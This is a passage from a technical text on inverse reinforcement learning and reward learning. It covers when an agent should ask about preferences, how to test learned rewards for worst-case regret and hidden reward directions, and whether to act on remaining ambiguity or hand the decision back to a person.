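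Waiting can also fail if the learner counts only the benefit to the task at hand. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, study software agents that book travel and shop for the same user over many tasks. In their example, knowing which seat a user prefers gains 0.05 per flight, and asking costs 0.15. An agent that considers one flight at a time never asks, although over four flights the answer would gain 0.20. They instead value a missing preference $m$ by

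$$\sum_{k}\mathbb E\big[\Delta U(\tau_k;m)\big]-C(m),$$

where $\Delta U(\tau_k;m)$ is the gain from knowing $m$ in future task $\tau_k$, and $C(m)$ covers both the user's effort and the risk of disclosing personal information. The agent estimates the gains on sample tasks and weights them by how often it expects each kind of task. If a question isn't worth asking yet, the agent can keep it and score it again later.

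Wang and colleagues used simulated users to test an agent that values a question by its benefit to future tasks as well as the current one. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the missing preferences worth asking about within the agent's budget were worth it only because the answers could be reused. Their agent acquired 80.3% of these, compared with 5.1% for an agent that considered only the current task. But asking about every unknown preference left users worse off than asking nothing. The agent's estimates depend on predicting future tasks, and adding up separate gains can count the same benefit twice when preferences overlap, as a preferred cabin class and a preferred seat might.

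A designer who can list the likely tasks should ask questions that span them. Questions about the whole reward are easiest to justify when the person answering is available only once, or when the system would have to act in a new task before anyone could answer questions about it.

### Testing the learned reward

The stopping rules rely on the learner's own assumptions, so the designer also needs a test that doesn't. A reasonable procedure is as follows:

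1. Before the questions begin, set aside environments that the learner cannot use for its questions. Include typical ones and some with changed dynamics.
2. Run the method alongside a baseline that chooses its queries at random. Give both the same way of learning from answers and the same amount of human effort, measured in minutes and including time spent waiting for questions.
3. In each held-out environment, plan a new policy for each learned reward.
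4. Measure the average and the worst regret of these policies under the true reward.
5. Check whether any part of the reward that matters in these environments was impossible to learn from the available questions.

A method with lower average regret can have higher worst-case regret. If one method loses 0.1 in each of ten environments and another loses 0.9 in one and nothing in the rest, the second has the lower average but could be much more dangerous. A small sample can also miss the environments with the highest regret. If 59 environments drawn at random all pass, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such environments would fail.

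The true reward is known only in simulations or when researchers assign people a reward to pursue. When people act on their own preferences, the designer can show them the behaviour each method produces in the held-out environments, without revealing which method produced it, and ask which behaviour they prefer. This tests the behaviour but doesn't give an exact figure for regret.

The designer can carry out most of the fifth step before anyone answers a question. In Villin and colleagues' setting, the directions of reward that an environment can reveal don't depend on the true reward. The designer can find them from the curvature $\mathcal H_P$ at a reward of zero, where the noisy expert acts uniformly at random, and then combine the directions from all the available environments. For a new environment $P$, the quantity to check is

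$$g_\perp(P)=\big\lVert\Pi_{\perp}\,\mathcal H_P(\theta)\,\Pi_{\perp}\big\rVert,$$

where $\Pi_\perp$ keeps only the directions that none of the available environments reveals. This is the quantity behind the transfer bias that more demonstrations cannot remove. The designer can test whether it is zero without knowing $\theta$, but needs an estimate of $\theta$ to calculate its size.

A direction can stay hidden even if the person passes through every part of the environment. Suppose that on every available morning, the route past the school also crosses the toll bridge. The driver's choices reveal the sum $\theta_1+\theta_2$ of the rewards for the school and the bridge, but not how much each contributes. To separate them, the designer needs to add a morning with a route past the school alone, or ask a different kind of question. If a driver with $\eta=10$ is indifferent between the routes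 on the new morning, the curvature is 2.5 and $g_\perp(P)$ is 1.25. For comparisons, a direction is hidden if moving along it doesn't change the difference in reward between the two options in any available pair.

The designer should test the stopping rule separately, using repeated simulations to count how often the learner stopped although its regret was above $\varepsilon$, and how often it kept asking although its regret was already low enough. Trinh and colleagues combine these errors in an F1 score, which weights them equally. A robot that stops correctly 80 times and errs 10 times scores 0.94 whether those errors are stopping too early or asking unnecessarily. Stopping too early may cause harm, while asking unnecessarily only wastes time, so the designer should report the two errors separately.

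### Acting on the ambiguity that remains

If the learner has to act before it knows enough, it needs a way to choose among the policies that are optimal for the rewards it hasn't ruled out. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) distinguishes best-case, worst-case and average-case methods. Best-case methods, the most common, pick any reward that fits the evidence and act as if it were true, which works only if the guess is good. Worst-case methods minimise the maximum regret, and average-case methods minimise the expected regret under a prior.

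With the pavement and grass closed, a best-case robot might pick −20 for the pond and cross. The average-case and worst-case robots both stay at home, where the maximum regret is 20 instead of 50. If staying at home were worth −40, the average-case robot would cross because crossing is better on average, but the worst-case robot would stay because the maximum regret is 30 for staying and 40 for crossing. The average-case robot crosses if staying is worth less than −37.5, and the worst-case robot crosses only if staying is worth less than −45.

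The figure of −45 is halfway between the pond's best and worst possible values, and it isn't one of the four values the robot considers possible. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the most robust estimate of a reward need not belong to the feasible set, although reward-learning methods usually look for one that does.

The worst-case choice suits a system whose probabilities are unreliable or whose rare losses would be unacceptable. It can be overly cautious, and it is generally hard to compute when the learner can choose any policy. The average-case choice is easier to compute because the learner only has to plan with the average reward, or centroid. But it depends on the prior, which may be biased even if it looks neutral.

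Suppose a person chooses between a room with one activity and a room with three, and every reward is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The best of three activities is usually better than a single one, so this prior favours the second room before the person has done anything. Lazzati and Metelli construct priors under which the person is equally likely to show any policy in the environment where the demonstrations take place. Under these priors, the centroid for a person who never makes mistakes is, after rescaling, 1 for each demonstrated action, 0 for every other action in the states the person visited, and $1/|A|$ for every action elsewhere. For a maximum-causal-entropy expert who can reach every state, the centroid is $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$.

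A learner can estimate these centroids from demonstrations alone, and planning with them is optimal in the original environment if the model of the person is correct. In a new environment, the resulting policy tends to repeat the person's actions. This happened in simulated grids where the arrow actions worked in reverse, but Lazzati and Metelli did not report how much reward it would lose. In the driver example, if there is no separate reward for reaching the office and a queue just means more time in the same state, the centroid gives the car a reward of 1 for every step on the ring road, so the car would queue there however long the roadworks lasted.

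### Handing the decision back

The learner can also let the person decide. In the closed garden, handing over the choice gains 7.5 on average if the owner always chooses correctly, so the robot should hand it over whenever interrupting the owner loses less than that. If the owner makes the wrong choice one time in five, the gain falls to 3. The robot also needs something safe to do while it waits, such as staying at home.

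Handing the decision to the person is useful when they can recognise the right action but can't put a value on it. However, their choice may settle only that decision. If the owner tells the robot to cross the pond, the robot learns that crossing is better than −30, but not whether the pond is worth −10 or −20.

A system can act alone where its possible loss is small and call the person where it is large. It could use Brown and colleagues' value at risk, which gives each state a score, to decide between the two. When nobody is available, the system can keep using an existing policy that is safe but not the best until the learned policy passes Trinh and colleagues' second stopping test. This test requires high confidence that the learned policy is better than the existing one by a chosen margin.
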